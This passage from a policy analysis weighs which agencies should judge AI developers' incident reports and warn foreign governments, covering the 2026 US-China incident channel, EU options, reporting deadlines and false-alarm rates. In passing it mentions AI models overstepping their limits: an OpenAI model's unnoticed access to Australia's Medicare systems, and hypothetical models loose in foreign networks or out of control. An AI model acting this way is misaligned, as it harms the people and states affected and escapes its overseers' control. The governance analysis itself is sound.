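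Cal OES also has a mixed record of managing technical contractors. Since 2019 it has spent more than $450 million on a new emergency-call system that it expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. It paused the work after reports of lost and misrouted calls, and decided that using several regional suppliers had made problems harder to resolve. The Senate committee's staff wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates had omitted or understated significant difficulties. Buying expert advice is much simpler than rebuilding a telephone network, but an office needs to be able to tell whether a contractor's work is sound to do either well.

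The earthquake council is a model for a better arrangement than any of these alone. Cal OES could employ a few specialists to read every report and keep a standing panel of outside experts whom it had already vetted for conflicts of interest and cleared to see confidential material. Some of these experts might come from national laboratories. At the August hearing, Anthropic's side said it wanted to work with such laboratories on tests using simulated copies of California's most critical networks. The panel could give a provisional opinion within a day or two, and the Warning Center could reach its members at night. The panel would also need a legal right to answers from the developer, because AI assessors, unlike seismologists, mostly lack their own instruments.

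The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November would provide some of what the office needs to judge reports. They call for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, so evidence from someone other than the developer would often exist before a report arrived. The proposed power to shut down dangerous models would make good judgement much more important. An official who misreads a report today might fail to pass on a warning, but with that power the official could cut off a service that millions of people use.

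Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent or the state used another fast route, such as the budget. An executive order might create an expert panel sooner, but developers probably wouldn't have to answer the panel's questions until legislators passed a law.

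## Which agency should send the notification

An agency that is good at assessing developers' reports may still be the wrong one to notify foreign governments. The United States and China each have to choose an office now, because in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By mid-November, neither had said publicly which office would staff it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

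US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters on 20 September that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Bessent had just met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who oversees trade negotiations with the United States. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments announced the outcome. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese State Council's version.

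| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text still calls it AI. This difference in wording is harmless, but the lack of any definition of an incident is a problem. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

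The channel described in the September texts could be either a line between leaders or a notification desk, and the two suit different offices. Some people have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone", but a line between leaders is for a crisis that both already know about. A notification desk tells the other side something it doesn't know, and most of its messages should be too routine to need a president's attention.

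Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the two countries expected to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. This would put the duty to notify on the government whose company built the model, as the nuclear convention does for reactors. But the channel is for incidents, so the US government would have no reason to use it for a capability report.

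EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what was reportable or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That danger also depends on which agency sends the alert, because governments read the same message differently when it comes from a defence ministry rather than a standards laboratory.

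Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither account mentions the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, and the plan might include the channel. It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November met separately or the Shenzhen meeting took its place. The presidents are due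 to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case, because it connects only two governments. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow. If they do, separate channels between pairs of countries would still leave out most small states.

Singapore has proposed something looser, a voluntary pilot for sharing incident reports. A pilot would let governments find wrong addresses and learn what recipients ask while nothing urgent is at stake, without first ratifying a treaty. But a government could withhold any report that embarrasses it. Singapore hosts none of the leading developers, so the pilot's value would depend on what larger countries chose to send. The European Commission might join early, since it already has an arrangement with Singapore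 for exchanging information on AI safety. Each participant would still have to pick an office to send and receive the reports, as Washington and Beijing must.

### Who could speak for Washington

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is the most thorough account of the American bodies with a claim to sending the notification. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which power and the ability to test models mostly belong to different officials. The table draws largely on this paper.

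| Body | Its claim | Its weakness as a sender |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Bessent led the talks and has the president's trust | A small staff with little background in AI |
| White House task force and Department of War | An under secretary is designing how developers will report incidents to the federal government | Foreign governments may take its warnings for military messages |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | The government's largest pool of people who test frontier models | No power over developers or releases |
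| State Department | Already notifies foreign governments of nuclear accidents | Cannot judge a model |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Cyber Director | Defend networks and coordinate cyber policy | Little to offer on biology or on how models behave |
| National Security Agency | Classified expertise in hacking | It is a spy agency |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department | Has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 | Covers a narrow range of dangers |

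The Treasury has its role because the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. Reuters' sources were already naming Bessent as the American lead in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Society expects that just coordinating the other agencies that want to take part will stretch his staff. The Treasury could negotiate the channel and then hand it to another agency to run. If it doesn't hand it over, the channel will depend heavily on Bessent's interest in AI and his standing with the president.

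The Department of War has a claim to send the notification because its under secretary, Emil Michael, is designing federal intake, the process by which developers' reports reach Washington. Designing the intake does not oblige the department to operate it or to discuss the results with foreign states. Whoever runs the intake may see the reports first, so the sending office will need a guaranteed copy, whichever department it belongs to.

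The department would be an awkward sender to Beijing. If the Pentagon announced that an American model was loose in Chinese computers, Chinese officers might suspect that the announcement was cover for a cyberattack. The two militaries are getting their own line anyway. At the September summit, the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Someone will have to decide, preferably in advance, which line to use when an AI agent gets into a military network.

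CAISI is the natural place for the technical work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre has been caught up in politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. According to Asia Society, officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause publishing its evaluations. A foreign government would have some reason to wonder whether a warning from CAISI, or the lack of one, was due to test results or politics.

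An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that security agencies working with CAISI can measure its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. This should improve the evidence behind any warning, but the agencies holding that evidence would be those least used to sharing it. A CAISI engineer who knew that a model had passed the threshold might not be allowed to tell the State Department's duty officer what the threshold was.

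A US state agency such as Cal OES cannot send the notification alone, because the Constitution leaves foreign relations to the federal government, and no foreign government could treat the agency's message as an official statement by the United States.

The choice also depends on which body in the receiving state would respond. China's foreign ministry speaks publicly for Beijing on the intergovernmental dialogue with the United States, as in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Asia Society thinks the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the security services. China also has no counterpart to CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and universities, some of which test models,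 but the association itself does not. An American engineer's question might therefore reach a Chinese professor who understands it but has no authority to reply.

### Five possible senders

Most governments choosing a national contact point for AI would consider the same few kinds of office. The table compares five of them in general terms, and individual countries will differ.

| Candidate | Round-the-clock cover | Technical judgement | Authority to speak for the state | Access to domestic reports | Credibility with the recipient |
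|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Rare | Growing | Limited | Best | Good with other regulators |
| AI security institute | Rare | Best | Little | Mostly what developers volunteer | Best with engineers |
| Cybersecurity agency | Usual | Good on hacking only | For technical alerts | Partial | Good, unless it belongs to a spy agency |
| Foreign ministry | Usual | None | Best | None without a new rule | Formal, but cannot answer questions |
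| Office under the head of government | Often, through a situation room | Little | Strong | Can usually demand it | High while the leader takes an interest |

#### The AI regulator

The argument for having a regulator send the notification is that it already has the reports and can demand whatever they leave out. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter come closest to this argument when they advise the AI Office on working with other jurisdictions, but they did not propose that the office run a duty desk. Asia Society does not consider a regulator for the American side because the United States has no federal regulator for frontier models.

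One argument against having the regulator send the notification is that developers may tell it less if they expect it to share the details abroad. Foreign governments may also see its warnings as an indirect form of regulation, and the current US government is already inclined to do so. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington would be suspicious of even an accurate message from a body that can fine American companies.

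#### The AI security institute

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), proposes standing ties between technical experts in key agencies of both countries. It suggests that each side might also promise to contact the other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. The commentary does not name an AI safety institute as the sender, but an institute would fit this role better than any other office. Engineers who compare test methods every month will know whom to call and how far to trust the answer. Institutes in several countries already share a network, which governments launched in November 2024 without China.

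Asia Society accepts that any serious talks on frontier models need CAISI but calls it "politically awkward as a formal diplomatic counterpart". CAISI's assessments of Chinese models have become part of the rivalry. Telling a foreign government that a domestic company's product is dangerous also has consequences for trade and diplomacy, and the head of a testing institute can't answer for those. If the institute had to ask permission each time, another office would in effect decide whether to notify, and the institute would only assess the danger. Having to answer a phone line at night would also waste the time of the few people who can test a frontier model.

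#### The cybersecurity agency

The known cases from 2026 favour a national cybersecurity agency, since the worst of them were break-ins. National cybersecurity teams routinely warn each other about break-ins. Hundreds of them exchange contacts and technical alerts through an international forum called FIRST. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, national teams or contact points inform other member states when a significant incident also affects them. A cybersecurity agency could start sending such AI warnings within weeks to foreign contacts who already read its messages.

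The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to become the lead American agency on frontier models, which Asia Society calls a "major power play". The bid concerns domestic governance, and Asia Society does not report any proposal for the office to run the foreign channel. It objects to the bid because it considers frontier AI broader than cybersecurity. That objection applies equally to notifications, since an officer who handles warnings about stolen passwords every day would have little idea which foreign laboratory to alert about a pathogen. Hacking is also the most sensitive subject between Washington and Beijing, given recent revelations of Chinese operations against American infrastructure, so a cyber agency would start with less trust from Beijing than from almost any other government.

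#### The foreign ministry

A foreign ministry can speak for the state, and its embassies and operations centre let it reach any government at any hour. Since 1988, the State Department has also run a watch centre, set up under an agreement with the Soviet Union, where officers exchange arms-control notifications with other governments day and night. Asia Society calls the department's arms-control bureau the "natural home" for the arms-control side of a dialogue with China, because the bureau already deals with escalation and emerging technology.

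The same analysis expresses doubt that an arms-control approach will work if the talks turn to testing and releasing commercial products. A foreign ministry also handles every other dispute with the recipient. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington and Beijing were discussing a trade truce, chip exports and oil shipments. A diplomat with a warning about an American model might well prefer to hold it until the presidents' meeting was over. Focal points for disease reporting complain of this kind of interference from other ministries. If a foreign ministry sent the notification, the interference would come from inside the sending office.

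#### An office under the head of government

Asia Society comes closest to an outright proposal. It suggests that a new White House AI lead, replacing David Sacks, could be a "logical focal point" for talks with other countries and draw on every agency for expertise and authority. Unlike any other candidate for sending the notification, the AI lead could order both the Department of War to hand over a report and the State Department to send it.

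The best argument against giving this job to the White House National Security Council or the State Department is that they jointly led the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the channel did not survive the change of president. Asia Society blames staffing by generalists with no institution behind them that could test or govern models. MacCarthy and Schonander say instead that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* partly supports both accounts. It describes American officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies, and a Chinese side that treated the talks as another way to steady the relationship, with the science, planning, internet and industry agencies in supporting roles.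 The American officials apparently knew the subject, but little remained to carry on the work after they left office.

A notification from an office close to the leader also causes more alarm. A call from the White House at 3 am suggests a crisis, even if the caller only wants to report a leaky test environment. A routine message from one watch officer to another is easier to accept, and China has refused calls at tense moments before. In February 2023, its defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

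The State Department is the best sender for the United States, mainly because the alternatives would need years to build the capacity its watch centre already uses every night. However, it is the least able of the five kinds of office to understand the message.

### One office sends and another judges

A government can accept that weakness if the sender doesn't have to judge the evidence. The health and nuclear systems both allow one office to answer the telephone and another to examine the evidence. Asia Society expects US-China cooperation to develop similarly, with technical channels between expert bodies and political oversight through diplomatic and security institutions.

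In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three separate links for cyber incidents. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical data. The State Department's watch centre and its Russian counterpart would exchange formal notifications and questions. A voice line would connect senior officials at the White House and the Kremlin in a crisis. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the watch-centre link to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. This was a complaint by the victim rather than a government's disclosure of a danger from its own side, so it is little evidence of whether states volunteer such information. But it shows that the link worked technically more than three years after the agreement, when relations were at a low point.

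More than a hundred states have also joined a United Nations directory for computer security, opened in May 2024, which invites each state to name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. A government could use the same contacts for AI incidents without creating a new office. But the technical contacts are mostly cybersecurity teams, so this would help with a rogue AI agent and hardly at all with a biological danger.

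The invented report about a pump controller used in a dozen countries shows how a split might run in Washington.

1. The federal intake office logs the report and sends it to CAISI and the State Department's watch centre at the same moment, so the watch officer knows something may be coming.
2. CAISI reads the test records. It asks CISA to confirm the flaw with the manufacturer, and writes a finding that includes how sure it is.
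3. CAISI drafts the warning itself, using the developer's version for foreign governments, and adds the name of an engineer who will take questions.
4. A designated official approves it. The official may refuse or cut the text, but must give a reason in writing.
5. The watch centre sends the warning to the dozen governments, chases acknowledgements, and connects any foreign engineer directly to the one at CAISI.

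For a report about pathogens, biologists, perhaps from the national laboratories, would replace CISA. The watch centre's role would stay the same, which is a large advantage for the recipients because they would need only one American address, however the US government rearranged its agencies.

One objection to involving a second office is that it adds delay and blurs responsibility. Asia Society's analysis supports this objection by identifying scattered functions as the main practical obstacle to any dialogue. A report may wait in a queue at each handover. If no warning goes out and a water system fails, CAISI can say it sent its finding, and the State Department can say nobody marked it urgent. With a single agency, a minister would at least know whom to hold responsible.

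Delay is a serious objection to using two offices, but it can be exaggerated. In the steps above, both offices start at the same time. Reading the evidence takes most of the time, and a single agency would have to do that too. I worry less about blurred responsibility than about the approval stage.

The official who approves a warning is the only person with a motive to hold it back, and a single agency would also have such an official.

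Three rules would deal with much of this. The approving official should hold a named post, as in the American arrangement for disease reports, so that it is clear who is responsible if no answer comes. The official should be able to withhold a warning but not rewrite CAISI's finding, because otherwise people who know less about the danger would reopen the technical question. The text should go out automatically if the official has not answered by a fixed time. Governments will like this last rule least, because they could no longer stop a warning by not answering.

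The offices also have to practise contacting each other. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact between the two capitals, and two American agencies need it just as much. A watch officer who has never called CAISI will hesitate to wake somebody there.

### Who would speak for the European Union

In the EU, the choice is also between levels of government, because the Commission and each of the 27 member states could send a warning. Under the EU treaties, the Commission represents the Union externally except in foreign and security policy, where the High Representative and the EU's diplomatic service take the lead. The treaties also leave national security to each member state alone. A report that a model can attack power grids concerns both a product on the single market and a threat to national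 security, so the Commission, the High Representative and the member states could all claim responsibility for it.

The AI Act strengthens the case for having the Commission send the notification. It gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and developers send their reports to the Commission's AI Office. A member state may not know about a case unless the Office shares it. The Act requires every member state to name a single point of contact, but that contact's role is to help carry out the Act, not to warn countries outside the EU.

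If the AI Office had learned of the Medicare access in August, the Commission would have had the evidence, and it would have made sense for the Commission to send the notification. If Germany's intelligence service instead discovered that thieves had copied a model's weights, the German government would have the evidence but might be unable to show it to the Commission, and would probably warn its closest partners itself.

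The EU and its member states would therefore both send notifications, in different cases, much as Euratom and its members share duties for nuclear accidents. The simplest division is for whichever obtained the evidence to send the warning and copy in the other. Without such a rule, a foreign government could receive one message from Brussels and a slightly different one from Paris, and have to work out whether they described the same model.

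The Commission could also divide the work between its AI Office, which would judge the report, and its Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which would send the warning. The centre handles requests for help after floods and earthquakes and has staff on duty at all hours. The EU's roughly 140 delegations abroad could then make sure that the right ministry had read the warning. The centre currently has no mandate for AI, and its officers would need a list of foreign AI contacts, which nobody has compiled.

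In some cases, the choice may depend on which sender the recipient would find more credible. A small country with no ties to Germany or France would probably take a message from the Commission more seriously than one from a single member state. The United States might take the member state more seriously, since the Commission investigates and fines American developers. A warning about an American model might get attention sooner if a friendly member state delivered it by telephone, provided the AI Office was allowed to tell that state what it knew.

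## How long the path takes and how many warnings it loses

If a warning is released automatically when an official doesn't answer, this saves time only after the warning has reached that official. In California, most of the permitted delay comes earlier, because developers have up to 15 days to report. Each check along the path also stops some warnings that foreign governments needed.

### The combined clock

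In the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, the 24-hour limit applies only to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A death that has already happened does not by itself shorten the usual 15 days, and METR's summary lists death or injury from loss of control under the 15-day limit. The 24-hour rule does not require the developer to tell Cal OES, so *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) overstates the rule's effect when it says the rule lets the state government respond rapidly. The paper gives the limit in New York's new law as 72 hours.

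The European Commission's code of practice sets four deadlines for the first report, depending on the harm. Each is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report may have gaps if the developer records what it doesn't yet know. The root-cause analysis can wait for later reports, which are due at least every four weeks, with a final one within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Anyone who warns another country in the first week will therefore probably not yet know the root cause.

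The table adds the health system's limits (48 hours to assess an event and 24 hours to notify) to each developer's deadline. No law applies these limits to AI, so the totals are hypothetical.

| Incident | Developer's deadline | Total with the health limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5 days |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 8 days |
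| EU: death | 10 days | 13 days |
| EU: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 18 days |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 4 days, if the developer tells Cal OES |
| California: any other critical safety incident | 15 days | 18 days |
| New York: safety incident | 72 hours | 6 days |

A routine California report could thus take 18 days to become a warning even if every office met its deadline and passed the file on instantly. But nothing limits the time between offices. Under SB 53, Cal OES "shall review" incident reports and "may transmit" them, but the law sets no deadline for either. The EU's deadlines apply to developers, not to the AI Office. If a report waits a week for an assessor and another week for the contact point, it will take 32 days to become a warning without anyone breaking a rule.

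Reporting deadlines also don't cover the time before a developer discovers an incident. Services Australia found OpenAI's email 84 days after the Medicare access, and up to 54 of those days had passed before OpenAI discovered the access.

Capability reports can be slower still. On California's default schedule, a developer that finds a dangerous ability just after sending one summary has three months until the next is due. In the hypothetical pump controller case, the developer planned to launch in eight weeks, so the public could have the model before Cal OES received the report.

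Tighter deadlines for officials would do little to shorten this delay, because the developer accounts for 15 of the 18 days in the California total. Similarly, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* predicted that the speed of outbreak reporting would depend more on local and intermediate offices than on the national office that tells the WHO.

Written limits do not show how long officials actually take, as the focal points' own reports of delay suggest. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 WHO outbreak reports from 2003 to July 2009 with reports of the same outbreaks on ProMED-mail, a public email service for news of disease. The WHO reports came out four days later on average and 54 days later in the worst case. These are publication dates, so the gap includes the time the WHO spent checking, and many of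 the outbreaks happened before the present Regulations applied. Still, a government that relied on the official channel would often have learned of an outbreak later than one that read ProMED-mail.

### What drills have measured

In November 2013, 58 states took part in an exercise simulating a terrorist attack with a radioactive bomb in the Moroccan port of Tangier Med. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) International Emergency Response Exercise* (2014) records the simulated explosion at 07:00. Morocco submitted its first message at 08:20, about 20 minutes later than scripted, and other states could read it on the IAEA's emergency website at 08:46.

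The format of a message made a large difference to how quickly the IAEA published it. Morocco sent four messages through the website's standard form, and the IAEA published each in 15 to 39 minutes. It also published 13 documents that Morocco had emailed, which took between 12 minutes and almost three and a half hours. Seven of them took more than two hours, including one reporting that the terrorists were threatening further attacks.

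Morocco's communication team struggled with translation, review and approval, and the work at times overwhelmed it, even though conditions were favourable. Participants knew the date of the exercise, though not the hour, and Morocco had held its own drill seven weeks earlier. An explosion is also easy to notice, whereas OpenAI took eight weeks to notice what its model had done in Australia.

The exercise also showed that Europol, the EU's police agency, could receive information from the IAEA but could not legally share its own non-public information, because the two had no cooperation agreement. It is unclear whether Cal OES may pass a capability report to Washington, and a drill that asked it to do so would likewise expose the problem at a time when the delay would harm nobody.

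Health drills measure whether officials send a notification. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) analysed 16 rounds of the WHO's annual simulation in the Western Pacific. On average, 80% of participants notified the WHO of the invented event. In 2024 the organisers reached all 35 participants by email, but only 20 sent a notification. The scenario that year was an outbreak of Oropouche virus, which is less familiar than influenza, the scenario in many earlier rounds. The study does not give how many hours participants took to notify the WHO.

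A drill for AI should record how long each warning takes to arrive and which ones fail to. It should also include some reports of harmless events, to measure how often assessors raise false alarms. The IAEA holds its largest exercises every three to five years, but AI offices would need to practise more often because the models and the staff will have changed by then.

### Four real dangers in 200 reports

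As an illustration, suppose an assessing agency receives 200 reports a year, four of which deserve an outward notification. Its assessor recognises 90% of the deserving reports and wrongly passes 5% of the others. The agency then sends 3.6 true warnings a year (90% of 4) and 9.8 false ones (5% of 196). Nearly three quarters of its warnings are false, even though the assessor judges about 95% of all reports correctly, because the other reports far outnumber the deserving ones.

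In the next example, a second assessor of equal skill joins the first. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one on a report does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

| Who must support a warning | True warnings a year | False warnings a year |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Both of two assessors | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Either of two assessors | 4.0 | 19.1 |

If both assessors must agree, the agency removes 95% of the false warnings but misses a real danger about every 16 months, instead of every two and a half years. The extra work is small if the second assessor reads only what the first has passed, which is 13 or 14 reports a year. But the second assessment would add 48 hours, taking the California total from 18 days to 20. The two assessors could avoid this delay by starting at the same time, but then both would have to read all 200 reports.

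Accepting a warning from either assessor catches almost every real danger but produces a false warning every 19 days. That could make sense when recipients can protect themselves with little disruption, for example by installing a software update, but much less so when the advice is to shut down a water system.

The 5% error rate is optimistic. At the rates Edelstein and colleagues measured for Annex 2, the agency would send 3.8 true warnings and about 122 false ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Annex 2 because their investigator had to apply it to every event, including those an experienced official would have dismissed immediately.

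The assumption that the assessors are independent is even more doubtful, because both would read the same developer's account, and if the developer left out a test, neither would see it. Many people also misjudge the same ambiguous cases. Haustein and colleagues found that only 42% to 60% of focal points agreed with experts on the four invented events that the experts judged not notifiable, compared with 76% to 91% on the five they judged notifiable.

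The second assessor stops far fewer false warnings if both assessors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the 196 harmless reports are ambiguous, and each assessor wrongly passes half of those and none of the rest. Each still has an error rate of 5%, but together they pass a quarter of the ambiguous reports. The agency then sends 4.9 false warnings a year, ten times as many as if the assessors' errors were independent. Shared errors do have one advantage, because the second assessor also blocks fewer of the real dangers that the first has recognised. The agency can make the check more useful by giving the second assessor different evidence. For the pump controller, one assessor could study the developer's test records while the other asks the manufacturer whether the flaw exists.

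Requiring a second official's approval does little to separate true warnings from false ones unless that official assesses the evidence. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) found that 40% of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify the WHO, which contributed to delays. If an official blocks one warning in ten for diplomatic reasons unrelated to the evidence, the 3.6 true warnings fall to 3.2, the same loss as with a second assessor, but the false ones fall only from 9.8 to 8.8.

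### Rules that release a warning sooner

A government can have warnings sent automatically unless a named official objects within a set time, such as the 24 hours that health officials have to notify. This limits the wait and lets through warnings that would otherwise be lost because nobody acted on them. It lets through the same share of false warnings as of real ones, so it works best after a second assessor has removed most of the false ones. An official who has no time to read the file may also object to be safe. The duty to give written reasons discourages this, and a yearly count of objections would show whether it was happening.

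Another rule would require copying the contact point on every report. The duty desk would get about four a week and could ask the assessor about any that had no follow-up. This would show how long reports wait between offices, which no law now limits, but it wouldn't improve the assessor's judgement or send anything abroad by itself. The drawback is that 196 sensitive files a year would go to people who don't need them and mostly couldn't judge them. In California, the need-to-know rule might forbid copying capability reports.

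A short notice would achieve nearly as much. It could contain a file number, the date, the countries that might be affected and the assessor's deadline for answering. It should also show whether the developer's report is a first version. A law firm's summary, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says one would expect the Commission's reporting template to have a clear field for this.

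The fastest rule is to send a *provisional alert* before the full assessment. If the alert went out within a day of the report's arrival, a routine California warning would go out after 16 days instead of 18, which is hardly worth the risk of error. A warning about an attack on critical infrastructure, under the EU's two-day deadline, would go out after three days instead of five, and those two days might matter a great deal.

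A quick reading lets more mistakes through. If the agency read reports quickly, recognising 95% of the real dangers but passing 20% of the harmless reports, it would send 3.8 true alerts and 39 false ones a year. It would have to withdraw the false ones, and recipients might stop reading before the withdrawals arrived.

Recipients would also need to know how certain the sender was, which a severity scale does not measure. The middle level in the scheme by Gomez and colleagues, "alert", covers incidents that fall short of escalation but reveal a wider weakness or matter across borders. A report that a developer may have lost control of a dangerous model is different because it is severe but unconfirmed. The sender should state severity and confidence separately.

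Health officials can first consult the WHO, which generally keeps what they tell it from other states. AI has no equivalent intermediary. Health officials seem to value this buffer. When Anema and colleagues asked 133 focal points about early communication, 31% worried that talking directly to their counterparts in a neighbouring country would needlessly alarm its government, while 16% had the same worry about talking to the WHO's offices.

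A false alert can do more damage between rivals than between allies, where it mostly wastes an engineer's afternoon. At the rates above, if every report concerned China, Washington would alert Beijing every eight or nine days that an American model might be threatening Chinese systems, and nine in ten of those alerts would be wrong. Chinese officials might disconnect networks unnecessarily, suspect that Washington was testing how they respond, or treat a true alert as another mistake.

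Washington could send provisional alerts to its allies and wait for a full assessment before warning Beijing. But if the danger was real and Beijing later learned that the allies had known days earlier, it would have reason to suspect a deliberate delay. Washington should not wait when a developer itself finds that its model is inside a Chinese network. That finding needs little assessment, and the intrusion looks more like an attack the longer Washington takes to admit it.
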